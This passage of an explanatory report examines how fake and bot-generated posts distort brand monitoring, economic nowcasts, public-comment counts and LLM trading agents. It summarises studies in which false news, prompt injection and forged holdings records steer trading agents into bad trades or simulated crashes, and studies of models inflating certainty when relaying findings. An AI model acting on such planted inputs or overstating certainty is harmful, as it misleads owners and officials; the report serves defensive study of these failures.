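| PeakMetrics | About 2.02 million posts over 18 days | 24% |
| Cyabra | Profiles, not posts | 21% |

These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. PeakMetrics' two main estimates cover different periods, and automated accounts seem to have been most active at the start. Cyabra's figure may be lower partly because it counted profiles rather than posts. If 21% of profiles were fake and each posted three times as often as a real one, they would produce 44% of the posts. The firms may also have set different thresholds for calling an account fake.

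Each figure is the share that a detector flagged, which may differ from the true contaminated share. PeakMetrics and Cyabra also have a commercial interest in companies worrying about bots. Their figures may still be accurate, but a company should want an outside check before relying on them.

PeakMetrics' own results suggest caution, because it found identical phrasing in 70% of the boycott posts but flagged only 49% of all boycott posts as automated. At least 21% of the boycott posts therefore used identical phrasing without being flagged, and some of these probably came from people who had copied a slogan. PeakMetrics also calls the bots "AI-driven", but posting the same sentence repeatedly doesn't require a language model.

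#### What a monitor would have shown

Suppose that 40% of genuine posts about the logo were negative, and that all the automated posts were. On the first day, with 44.5% of posts automated, a monitor would have reported

0.445 + 0.555 × 0.40 = 0.667

or 67% negative. This is the mixture equation from the estimates of comment support, applied to posts. With the automated share at 24%, the figure would have been 54%. A manager who saw it fall from 67% to 54% might think that the apology had worked, although no real person's opinion had changed.

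The 40% is invented for the example, and some automated posts may have been neutral or positive, so the real error could have been much smaller. Even a figure that excluded every automated post would describe only people who post about Cracker Barrel on X, many of whom may never eat there.

#### Whether bots caused the reversal

Bots probably made the backlash look larger than it was. The evidence that they changed the company's decision is much weaker.

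PeakMetrics traced the early posts criticizing Cracker Barrel to human-run meme and activist accounts, and accepts that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction". If its 24% estimate for automated posts is right, deleting them all would still have left about 1.5 million posts over the 18 days, so the company would have faced a large backlash anyway.

People who were certainly real also put pressure on the company. It brought back the old logo on the day the president told it to, and its share price had been falling. Cyabra links the fall of about 10.5% to the surge in fake profiles, but investors had other reasons to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that customer traffic was already 16% below its 2019 level a year before the new logo. Durbin reported that the shares had been falling for more than a week by 26 August, so the fall would have started when the logo was introduced or slightly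 before.

Bots could still have mattered indirectly by making the subject trend, so that more journalists and politicians noticed it. An hour-by-hour record of automated posts, posts by people with large followings, and press coverage would help to test this. If the bots became active only after the prominent critics did, the claim would be hard to defend.

Cracker Barrel's problems continued after it brought back its old logo. Its shares rose by as much as 7.4% before the market opened the next morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025). But by early November they were down about 32% for the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Stock Tumbles and CEO Is in Hot Seat* (2025).

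#### Customers, or the press and investors

A company in this position may want to know what its customers think and to predict what journalists, politicians and investors will do. The same fake posts affect these two tasks differently.

Fake posts distort an estimate of customers' opinions because bots aren't customers. But they can also influence what the press and investors do. For example, a reporter sees a boycott trending and writes about it, then a shareholder reads the article and sells. Deleting suspected bots would therefore improve the estimate of customer opinion but could make a forecast of tomorrow's headlines worse.

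A monitor should therefore keep both the count of all posts and the count without suspected bots, and label each with its purpose. The communications team can use all the posts to prepare for calls from reporters. The people deciding on the logo need the filtered count, and preferably some evidence from actual customers. A board that sees only "67% negative" may think the figure describes its diners' opinions when it is a warning about publicity.

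### How a nowcast works

An economist faces a similar problem when she uses posts to estimate consumer confidence before the official survey comes out. She might start with several years of public posts about jobs and prices. A model labels each post as positive or negative, and she calculates the negative share for every month. She then fits an equation to the months for which she already has official figures, for example:

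confidence index = 120 − 0.5 × negative share in per cent

If 40% of this month's posts are negative, the nowcast is 100. When the official figure appears, she records the nowcast's error. She should judge the method on months she didn't use to fit the equation, and compare it with the simple guess that confidence is the same as last month. Confidence often changes little from month to month, so a nowcast can look accurate but be no more accurate than that guess.

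Official statisticians have had some success with this approach. In *Social Media Sentiment and Consumer Confidence*, published by the European Central Bank, Daas and Puts (2014) of Statistics Netherlands found that sentiment in Dutch social media posts closely followed the country's monthly consumer confidence survey, with a correlation of up to 0.9. But that result dates from before language models could write convincing posts cheaply, and the correlation may not hold once different accounts are producing the posts.

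#### A trend made of synthetic posts

A slow increase in fake posts is harder to notice on a chart than a sudden burst because it looks like a change in opinion.

Suppose real people's opinions don't change for a year, but automated negative posts grow by one percentage point of the total each month. After twelve months they make up 12% of all posts, and the negative share has risen from 40% to 47.2%. Using the same equation, the nowcast falls from 100 to 96.4, or about 0.3 points a month, too little to trigger an alarm for unusual movements. An analyst might write that households are gradually losing confidence.

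The economist could detect the problem from the official figures, because the survey would stay at 100 while the nowcast fell further below it. She should therefore check the direction of her errors as well as their size. If errors were equally likely to be high or low, six in a row would fall on the same side only about once in 32 times.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases in the United States from internet searches, had errors of this kind. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. They pointed to problems such as changes in Google's own search service, not to fake searches. Adding recent official data improved the estimates considerably, and an economist could correct for contamination in the same way without knowing what caused the drift.

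Regularly refitting the equation makes this correction automatic, but it can cause an error if the bots are later removed. By the end of the year, the refitted equation might have a baseline of 47.2% negative and correctly give 100. If the platform then deleted all the bots, the negative share would drop back to 40%, the nowcast would jump to 103.6, and the economist would report a recovery that hadn't happened.

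She can reduce the problem by following a fixed group of accounts created before the period she is studying, and by counting each account once a month. New bots can't enter that group, but people stop posting, and someone can buy or hack an old account, so she would need to renew the group occasionally. She should do so on a set date, and compare the old and new groups over the same few months before switching.

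### Trading on false news

Markets reacted to false posts long before language models could trade. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Prices recovered once people learned the report was false.

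A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads market data and news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Customers of the American brokerage Robinhood had opened more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. Several research groups have tested how these agents respond to false information, but only on historical or simulated data.

#### TradeTrap

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of trading agent by replaying American share prices from one October. Each agent started with $5,000 and could choose from about 100 large companies. An "adaptive" agent decided which tools to use and when, while a "procedural" agent went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading. The researchers left the prices unchanged but replaced some of the news with invented crises and breakthroughs.

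Over the month, the adaptive agent returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news. The run with fake news ended about $317 behind the run with genuine news.

The procedural agent returned 5.83% with fake news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its baseline without fake news. Their results for this test don't include a procedural run without fake news, so this is hard to confirm. In two of their other experiments, the procedural agent returned only 0.91% and 0.99% without fake news. The fake news may have helped it by luck, or the runs may not be comparable. The tests also cover a single month and leave out trading fees.

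In testing, the procedural agent lost 61% of its money when it was given false records of its own shareholdings, which did more damage than fake news. A firm that protects only its news feed would still be exposed to this attack.

#### Fake News, Real Crashes

Wang and Saxena tested a simpler agent, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. They recorded the agent's decision based on ordinary news, then added a false item and checked whether the decision changed.

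False financial information changed the model's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection, which is text that tries to give the model new instructions. Two of the false reports changed the decision in every test on all 15 stocks. The decision never changed in 150 repeated runs without any false item, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

False reports probably worked better than instructions because a trading agent is supposed to act on news, so it can make a bad trade without disobeying its owner. The agent also responded strongly to whether a claim sounded credible. Removing some signs of credibility from one false report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although it still described the same event.

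Larger models were still vulnerable. In a smaller test with the most successful kinds of false item, GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time and GPT-5 45%. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

Over two months, the researchers ran false-news campaigns against accounts holding $10,000 of their own money. False good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than they would otherwise have been, mainly because one stock rose sharply. False bad news left them $309 worse off. The campaigns controlled what the agent bought or sold, but the market determined whether those trades made money, so an owner who checked only the account's profit could miss the manipulation.

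#### When only some posts are fake

Social media feeds mix real and fake posts, so testing a mixture is closer to the brand-monitoring problem. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of fake posts read by a trading system from 15% to 75%. The system traded Apple shares in November 2021, using separate models to read social media, news and company accounts.

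Fake posts that were randomly positive or negative did hardly any harm. When they were all negative, the system's return fell by 0.6 percentage points with 15% fake posts, 3.2 points with 30%, and 4.4 points with 75%. The harm depended mostly on whether the bots all posted the same sentiment, which a monitor that tracks only the number of bots would not detect.

Other systems can be harmed by a smaller share of fake posts than the 30% at which the jump occurred. A single model that read everything itself lost 5.2 points with only 15% fake posts. The study covers one stock in one month, and Sua and colleagues note that the effects could differ in a long market decline. Negative posts might improve an agent's return when the share price is falling.

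#### Many agents at once

One deceived investor barely affects a share price, but thousands of agents may read the same post and react alike. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied this in a simulated market. They first asked three models what each would do with 300 shares after an unsourced headline about an official investigation. Two sold every time and the third sold 77% of the time, usually the whole holding.

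Groups of agents with these habits then traded one stock for an hour. The headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on one of the models, the headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs. It did so in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400.

The exact numbers depend on the simulation, which represented a thinly traded stock and had every agent take four minutes to decide, concentrating their sales. When each agent worked at its own pace, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did in 97%. Real agents also have different owners and hold different shares. The simulation shows that a crash is plausible, but not how likely one is.

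The researchers also gave the models four real hoaxes. On the 2013 Associated Press tweet, one model sold in 96% of its decisions when the text said "the President", but in 28% when it named Barack Obama. Many of its replies to the version naming Obama mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. The model had apparently recalled the event, which wouldn't help against a new hoax. Another model nearly always responded correctly to the tweet by holding its shares and asking for confirmation, but it sold everything after a fake company press release.

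### A second source that is costly to fake

Asking a model to identify fake articles is an unreliable safeguard. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of systems that forecast events from news, models classified 92% to 100% of invented articles as fabricated, but also 20% to 68% of genuine passages. The models could not check events that happened after their training, so any recent news could look suspicious. A filter based on their answers would discard much of the news that makes a forecast useful.

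A better test is whether data outside the stream of posts changes too. Someone can create 10,000 angry posts in an afternoon, but faking a restaurant chain's sales would require a great many real purchases. Visits to Cracker Barrel fell after the backlash, by roughly double digits compared with a year earlier, according to Modern Restaurant Management's *Why Fake Outrage Is a Real Business Concern*. That is good evidence that real customers stayed away, but it doesn't prove that they disliked the logo. Some may have reacted to the publicity or the reversal, and the chain had been losing customers for years.

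Visits also change too slowly to guide a decision that has to be made within a week. A customer panel is faster. If a chain put the question to a random sample of its loyalty scheme members and 400 answered, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, as long as those who answered resembled those who didn't. The chain could ask the same question before launching a logo to get a baseline.

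Trading agents can use price history as a second source. In a Bitcoin experiment in *AutoRedTrader* (2026), adding it modestly reduced the success rate of false news, from 26.67% to 18.33%. However, prices are no longer independent evidence once other agents have acted on the same false report, because their sales push the price down and seem to confirm the report.

#### What checks on the source can do

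Wang and Saxena propose checking where each news item comes from, but *Fake News, Real Crashes* did not measure how well this works, and neither did TradeTrap. The closest measurement comes from a forecasting study, *The Corroboration Illusion*, in which Lu and Zhang (2026) asked small language models to estimate the chances of 500 events using a collection of 17.4 million news articles. When one invented article was added per question, 56% of the forecasts that could cross the 50% line in the intended direction did so.

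Some of that movement was noise, since about 12% of forecasts crossed the line when the researchers simply ran the system again. The forecasters were also poor even without fake articles. Giving every event a 15% chance would have been more accurate. A stronger system might be harder to mislead.

Lu and Zhang then accepted articles only from the 2,000 most common publishers. This stopped fakes from unknown publishers almost completely. Fakes that carried the name of an accepted publisher worked as well as before, because the system relied on a label that anyone could write. A firm therefore needs a way to verify that an article came from the named publisher, such as a direct connection to that publisher's feed.

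Checking the source isn't enough when the real channel carries a false report. The 2013 tweet came from the Associated Press's own account, and the fake press release in Wang and Saxena's test had originally gone out through a wire service. Wang and Saxena conclude that checking the source's name would probably not have caught any of the four hoaxes. An agent also needs an independent report of the event, and two websites that copied the same story count as only one source.

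A trading system's structure can help it compare sources, but adding more models does not by itself protect it from false information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested a design in which three models analysed the information separately and a fourth combined their findings for the trader. False items changed only 9% of its decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent in the same test. When the three models debated each other instead, false items changed 74% of decisions, because the discussion tended to turn the false report into a consensus.

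### A delay before acting

Waiting gives people time to deny a false report and lets an early burst of bots fade. In the Cracker Barrel example, the reading was 67% negative for the first day and 54% for the full period. The company could have spent a few days surveying customers while telling reporters it was listening. However, waiting doesn't help against the slow increase in synthetic posts described earlier, and a company can't wait for a survey before responding to a real safety complaint.

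A company can wait longer before taking actions that are harder to undo. It can acknowledge complaints within an hour, but wait for evidence from customers before it scraps a redesign. If posts claim that a restaurant chain's food is making people ill, the chain should check with its restaurants at once, even if half the accounts look automated.

Trading programs can use a short automatic freeze. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the agents stopped placing orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the language model to decide. They compared this with other controls, using 400 agents and the same fake headline:

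| Control | Average deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Limits on each agent's holdings and losses | 3.6% |
| Automatic ten-minute freeze | 1.1% |
| A second source must confirm the headline | 0.1% |

The last result follows almost directly from the researchers' assumption that no second source would confirm the headline. When the check failed for half the agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The freeze is more convincing because it responds to the price and doesn't need to recognise false news. The trading pause that American exchanges already use did not start in any of 300 runs, because the price fell gradually enough to stay within its limits.

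### Limits on what one signal can do

A firm can also limit the damage from a false signal that gets through every check. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one false item typically led an agent to trade about $16,000 of the $20,000 available to it. If the brokerage's software capped trades based on unconfirmed news at 5% of that money, the agent could trade at most $1,000. The cap has to be enforced outside the language model, because the model might otherwise make an exception.

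TradeTrap gives some indirect support for such limits. When given fake news, the adaptive agent at one point had 77% of its money in a single stock, and its account fell as much as 4.9% from its peak. The procedural agent never had more than 19% in one stock, and its largest fall was 1.0%. The agents differed in other ways too, so the limit on concentration may not explain the whole gap.

Investors often limit their losses with a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically once a price has fallen to a certain level. In the simulated market, stop-losses made the price fall by more than half in 400 of the 450 shocks tested, as each round of sales triggered the next. Limits that simply stopped an agent from trading did not have this effect.

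An economist can apply the same idea to a nowcast, for example by letting social media move the estimate by at most one point until card spending or a survey confirms the change. In the earlier example, this would have limited the false decline to one point instead of 3.6. But she would also be late to report a real fall in confidence. She can see how late by applying the limit to past downturns.

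Freezes can also interrupt trading when there is no shock. The ten-minute freeze did so 0.6 times an hour on average for one model's agents and 2.4 times for another's, though a less sensitive setting reduced both figures. A freeze could also prevent owners from selling after bad news that turns out to be true, so the simulation included a real 8% fall in the company's value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price roughly another 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits on holdings and losses, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But the simulated market always contained buyers who knew what the company was worth, and a real market may not have enough of them.

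## Testing the system, reporting its result and deciding whether to act

Wang and Saxena could judge their trading freeze because they had created the shocks and knew what the share was worth. An agency can test a comment-analysis system in much the same way, by adding fake comments to a file for which it already knows the answer and measuring how much the system's answer changes.

### A test with planted fakes

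The agency needs a set of past comments whose senders are known to be real and whose positions and themes staff have recorded by hand. Comments whose senders have replied to a confirmation sample would do. An ordinary old consultation is a poor choice because it may contain undetected fakes. An unpublished file is better than a public one because a model's training data may include the outcome of a well-known consultation.

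Staff then make four versions of the file, in which 0%, 10%, 30% and 70% of the comments are synthetic. These are shares of the finished file, so reaching 70% with 1,000 authentic comments takes 2,333 synthetic ones, not 700. A real file can exceed even the highest level, as the UK vaping file did at 76% fake.

Suppose that 550 of the 1,000 authentic comments support a proposal and that every fake opposes it:

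| Fake share | Fakes added | Support in the whole file | Ordinary margin of error | Bounds if the analyst knows the fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 55% | ±3.1 points | 55% |
| 10% | 111 | 49.5% | ±2.9 points | 44% to 55% |
| 30% | 429 | 38.5% | ±2.5 points | 12% to 55% |
| 70% | 2,333 | 16.5% | ±1.3 points | 0% to 55% |

The right answer is 55% in every row. The ordinary margin of error shrinks as fake responses are added, because its formula counts each one as another respondent. A system that reported this margin would appear most certain in the last row, where its estimate is wrong by almost 40 points.

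For each version, staff record the system's estimate, list of themes, recommendation and stated uncertainty. They should run each version several times because a model's answers vary. The person operating the system shouldn't know which version they are running.

#### Passing and failing

The agency should set the pass mark before the test. These thresholds are a starting point, and an agency could reasonably choose others:

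- On the clean file, the estimate is within three points of the hand count and the range is narrow enough to be useful. Without this condition, a system could pass by always answering "0% to 100%".
- On every file, the stated range includes the true 55%. It widens as the fake share rises, unless the system has correctly found and removed the fakes.
- Every theme that at least 5% of the authentic comments raise stays on the list. A theme that only the fakes raise may appear too, but with a link to the comments it came from.
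- The recommendation may change from "adopt" to "check first". If it changes to "withdraw", the system fails.
- The system discards no more than 1% of authentic comments, and it doesn't discard campaign letters or AI-assisted comments more often than others.

The last condition is meaningful only if the file includes form letters sent by real people and comments that real people polished with a chatbot. Otherwise, a system that deleted all duplicates and all AI-written text might get a perfect score.

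A pass applies only to the model and the kinds of fake comment tested. A supplier may replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, and the new model may sort comments differently. Staff should therefore repeat the test with every new model. Because senders change their methods, staff should also add each new kind of fake that investigators expose. The test set should include at least exact copies, reworded copies, comments from invented people with varied arguments, and comments containing instructions to the model. Some fakes should support the proposal and others oppose it. The agency should withhold part of the set from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to pass.

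Submission records are the hardest part to imitate. If staff paste fakes into a spreadsheet, they have to make up arrival times and internet addresses, and the test result will partly depend on how well they do it. Sending the fakes through a copy of the web form takes longer but produces real records.

### What a report should contain

A system that passes the test can still mislead an official if it reports only one number. The table below is an example report on the Project Jupiter comments, based on Attorney General Torrez's findings as Bowling reported them.

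| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of the people who really commented support the air quality permit? |
| Answer | Unknown. The comments fit any level of support from 0% to 100%. |
| Unverified share | We have not verified the senders of the 17,419 comments. Two groups, 84% to 88% of the total, need particular attention: 10,000 to 10,600 copies of a supporting form letter, and about 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, from 17 internet addresses. |
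| Checks run | Investigators compared texts, internet addresses and a list of supporters. Several officials denied writing or authorising comments that one computer sent in their names. We have no replies from a random sample of senders. |
| Exclusions | The answer relies on neither large group. If we restore both as genuine, support is 57% to 73%. With only the form letters it is 79% to 100%, and with only the comments from the 17 addresses it is 0% to 37%. These figures allow for 10,000 to 10,600 form letters and count all 4,700 comments from the 17 addresses as opposed. |
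| What would change the answer | Replies from a random sample of the people named in each large group. |
| Suitable use | Finding arguments that need a reply. Not suitable for measuring support. |

The one-line summary "About 60% of public comments support the permit" would be misleading. The form letters alone make it roughly true of the comments, but an official would probably think it meant 60% of people. "Most comments on Project Jupiter were fake" would also mislead, because Torrez did not establish that.

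An official figure could produce a third misleading summary. The New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026) says that by 7 August people had reported about 42 of more than 17,500 comments as possibly fraudulent. That is 0.2% of the file, but it includes only comments that someone found out about and complained about. KANW's *New Mexico AG to investigate ‘alleged fraudulent’ letters supporting Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers had described the problem more accurately in July, as "an unknown, but potentially substantial number" of fraudulent comments. The specimen is more useful than that phrase because it shows an official which comments are in doubt and what would settle the matter.

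### Words, ranges and grades

People interpret words such as "possible" and "likely" very differently, though a busy official might prefer them to a numerical range. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%.

Models and people also differ in the numbers they attach to such expressions. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 of them into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For "possible", however, the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher number than people did. A model that estimates an even chance might therefore write "it is possible that most real commenters object", and an official might read that as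 one in three.

An agency can reduce the confusion by defining terms such as "likely", which means 55% to 80% on the standard scale American intelligence analysts use. But a scale only helps when someone has a probability to express. The Project Jupiter comments aren't enough to estimate one, so calling majority support "likely" would add an unstated assumption about the senders.

A range avoids that problem, but "14% to 57%" looks like the margin of error on a poll, where values near the middle are more plausible than those at the ends. Bounds on a contaminated file don't make the middle values more plausible, and a report should include this caveat next to the numbers.

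Confidence scores are worse, because readers don't agree on what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the proportion of the answer that was right. One assumed that "very confident" meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

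Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, on gardening, mathematics or medicine. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence. People rated correct answers higher than incorrect ones by almost exactly the same amount. The confidence label, which may be wrong, therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, although both effects were small. Each person judged a single screenshot about an everyday question, so officials reading a briefing may behave differently.

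Models also tend to overstate their certainty, which *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes as an established finding, so an agency shouldn't ask the model how sure it is of an opinion estimate. Ordinary software can calculate the estimate's range from the counts and a stated upper limit on the share of the data that is fake.

Intelligence analysts also grade their sources. In the Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, a letter from A to E rates how reliable a source has been, and a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) rates the information itself. An F or a 6 means that nobody can judge. An anonymous comment that points out an arithmetic mistake in a permit application would start as F6. Once an engineer confirms the mistake, the comment becomes F1, and the agency can act on it without knowing who sent it.

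Grades like these work well for arguments and facts but help little with a count, because 10,000 comments graded F could shift the percentage a lot or not at all, depending on who sent them. A good report would grade the claims, give a range for the level of support, and define words such as "likely" if it uses them.

### Advice passed from one AI to another

A careful report may not reach the official intact. One AI system may analyse the comments, a second may put the result into a briefing, and a third may condense the briefing for a minister. "Support could be anywhere from 14% to 57%" might become "support is around 36%" and then "a minority support the rule".

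Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this kind of drift. They asked five models to reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote the findings as news, the figure reached 75% for one model. Journalists' versions of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though their task wasn't exactly the same.

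Most of the models made statements sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. Repeated rewriting made the radiology sentences worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. The scientific sentences changed mostly on the first rewrite.

These figures depend on a model's judgement of tone, and people often disagree about tone, but the model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did. Belem and colleagues tested science and medicine, so the rates may differ for opinion reports, but the caveats about a comment file are no easier to keep.

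Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. Adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. The models then weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, so the errors roughly cancelled out in the average, but many individual sentences were still wrong. Larger models were not consistently better.

A caveat can also disappear altogether. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracked one fact in a summary that a model kept rewriting as new material came in. By the thirtieth session, the fact had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. Within the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit and the fact was cut along with the end of the text. Caveats often come at the end of a report, so this kind of cut would remove them first. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*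 (2026) found that information was also lost when one agent passed what it had worked out to another, in all six models it tested.

#### Fields that travel with the number

An agency can protect the essential caveats by putting them in separate fields, which software copies unchanged while the models rewrite only the prose. For the file of 10,000 comments with up to 3,000 fakes, the record might contain:

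- Range: 14% to 57% support, with no best estimate
- Population: authentic senders, not the general public
- Assumption: at most 30% of comments are fake
- Source: the file's identifier and the date of collection
- Unverified groups: the identifier and size of each
- Permitted use: finding arguments, but not publishing a level of support or triggering an automatic action
- Expiry: the date after which someone must rerun the checks

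A program that receives a percentage without a range or a source should treat the percentage as missing. This matters most for trading and other automatic decisions, where no person will notice a missing caveat. Belem and colleagues did not test records with these fields, but software that copies "14% to 57%" can't reword it. A model may still leave out the range and source in the last step, when it writes for a human reader, so the finished briefing should print those fields as well.

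#### Two advisers, one file

Suppose a minister's AI assistant queries two analysis tools about Project Jupiter, and both report that about 60% of commenters support the permit. Both tools analyzed the same 17,419 comments, so the second result is not independent evidence.

Part of the problem is that models make similar mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Buying the second tool from a different company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models used as judges and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another when each judge's vote counted as separate evidence,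 but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for shared errors.

Contamination is harder to deal with than shared errors, because two perfect models with nothing in common would still take in the same fake comments. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of agents that read one shared feed. The groups accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge model that could see the original material reviewed their conclusions.

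Honest agents can also keep a false report circulating. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), they sometimes went on relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. An agent that joined after that would have heard the evidence only from honest agents.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for copying that checks whether an agent would have voted differently if it hadn't seen the others' messages. This test would not catch the minister's two tools, because they never communicated, but the source field would. If two reports list the same file, the assistant should count them as one piece of evidence, along with any news article based on that file. Even this check is incomplete, since one operator may have posted on two platforms, in which case two files with different identifiers can contain the same campaign.

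### When to act and when to check first

An agency can act on a wide range if the best choice is the same at both ends. If it isn't, the agency should weigh the expense and delay of a check that could narrow the range against the losses it could prevent.

Suppose a council uses an open web form to ask people whether they would use a new night bus. Of 10,000 replies, 4,000 are yes, and the council is confident that at most 3,000 replies are fake. Between 1,000 and 4,000 of the yes replies therefore come from real future passengers. Suppose also that each passenger is worth £80 a year to the council in fares and other benefits.

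If a small bus costs £60,000 a year, the council gains £20,000 with 1,000 passengers and £260,000 with 4,000. It should run the bus either way, so paying to find the fakes would waste money.

If the only suitable bus costs £200,000, the ends of the range point in opposite directions:

| Choice | 1,000 real passengers | 4,000 real passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the bus | Lose £120,000 | Gain £120,000 |
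| Don't run it | £0 | £0 |

Suppose the council thinks the bus is equally likely to make or lose £120,000. Without a check, running it would break even on average, the same as not running it. With a reliable check, the council would run the bus only if it expected to make money, so it would gain £120,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £60,000. The check is therefore worth up to £60,000. If contacting a sample of respondents costs £10,000 and the delay costs another £15,000, the council should check first.

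The council shouldn't always pay for the check. If it already had good reason to put the chance of 4,000 passengers at only 5%, the check would be worth 5% of £120,000, or £6,000, and the council should drop the bus without checking. At these prices, a check pays for itself whenever the council puts that chance between about 21% and 79%. Two councillors who disagree strongly about who sent the fakes may therefore still agree to check.

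The example leaves out the values between the two ends and assumes that the check gives the right answer. If few people in the sample responded, the check would be worth much less. Looking at just the ends also works only if the payoff rises steadily with the number of passengers. If 2,500 passengers would overcrowd one bus without justifying a second, the council has to look at the middle of the range too.

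The New Mexico Environment Department's decision to hold a public hearing on Project Jupiter seems sound whether the comments were real or many were fake. Real comments would mean that thousands of people cared about the permit, and if many were fake, a hearing would let people speak for themselves. The permit itself should depend mainly on emissions and the law, so the department may never need to know the level of support.

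### When nobody can verify the file

Sometimes the check fails because people don't reply or the technical records no longer exist. Torrez's October letter sets out several steps for that situation, and their costs vary widely.

The first step is to preserve the records, because every later step depends on them. Torrez asked the department, the developers, and the developers' consultants and vendors to do this. It takes few resources, and an agency should do it as soon as the first complaint arrives, because many systems automatically delete internet addresses and submission times.

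Torrez also asked the department to set the flagged comments aside and mark them as unverified. This is much better than deleting them, because staff can restore a comment if its sender confirms it. But setting aside both large groups would leave only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments, and some of the comments set aside may be sincere. Staff should keep reading the flagged comments for arguments and tell the people named as senders how to confirm their comments.

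Torrez wanted the hearing officer to rule on whether the flagged comments should count in determining "significant public interest". A ruling lets supporters and opponents argue the point in public, which they can't do if staff quietly apply a filter. It may matter less in this case because the department has already ordered a hearing, and the unflagged comments might show enough interest by themselves.

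Reopening the comment period is the most expensive step, and Torrez suggested it only if nobody can verify the records. With the department's new confirmation emails, a second round should produce a better set of comments. But some people who commented honestly the first time won't comment again, particularly those with little free time, while an organised sender can easily do so. An agency that needs to measure opinion would usually do better to commission a random survey.

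### Stalling a decision with fake comments

An opponent of a project could exploit this caution by sending 5,000 crude fake comments in favour of its permit, reporting them, and demanding that the agency investigate. If every contaminated file led to months of verification, the opponent could delay a hospital or a power line with a script that takes an afternoon to write.

The decision rule requires a check only when the result could change the choice and is worth the wait. Most permits and regulations depend on evidence and legal standards, and fake comments can't delay a decision that doesn't use the comment count. An agency can also announce a deadline for verifying the comments before the comment period opens. If it can't verify them in time, it will answer the arguments, ignore the totals and decide.

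The fallback for when comments can't be verified has to be neutral. If an agency said it would approve any permit whose comments it couldn't verify, supporters would have a reason to submit fake ones, and opponents would have the same reason if it said it would refuse. Deciding on the evidence the agency would have had without a comment count gives neither side much to gain from faking comments.

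Sabotage of a real campaign is harder to handle. Suppose 4,000 residents send the same letter against a quarry, and the quarry's owner adds 1,000 fakes with identical wording. If the agency sets the whole group aside, the owner has kept 4,000 real letters from being counted, at almost no cost. The agency should instead contact a random sample of the listed senders and ask whether they sent the letter. If nearly everyone in the sample replies and about 80% confirm, the agency can report roughly 4,000 genuine letters without identifying each fake.

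These replies don't fully answer the objection. Someone who only wants a three-week delay still gets it if the check takes three weeks. A few decisions also depend on how many people respond, as when a rule requires a hearing once enough people ask for one. For those decisions, the agency should verify people as they submit, so that it doesn't have to argue about the file afterwards.

### How much of the filter to publish

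An agency that removes suspicious comments has to decide how much of its method to reveal. If it announces that it flags any form with three answers and no written text, the next sender will give four answers and write a sentence. A limit on comments per internet address is just as easy to avoid once the sender knows it.

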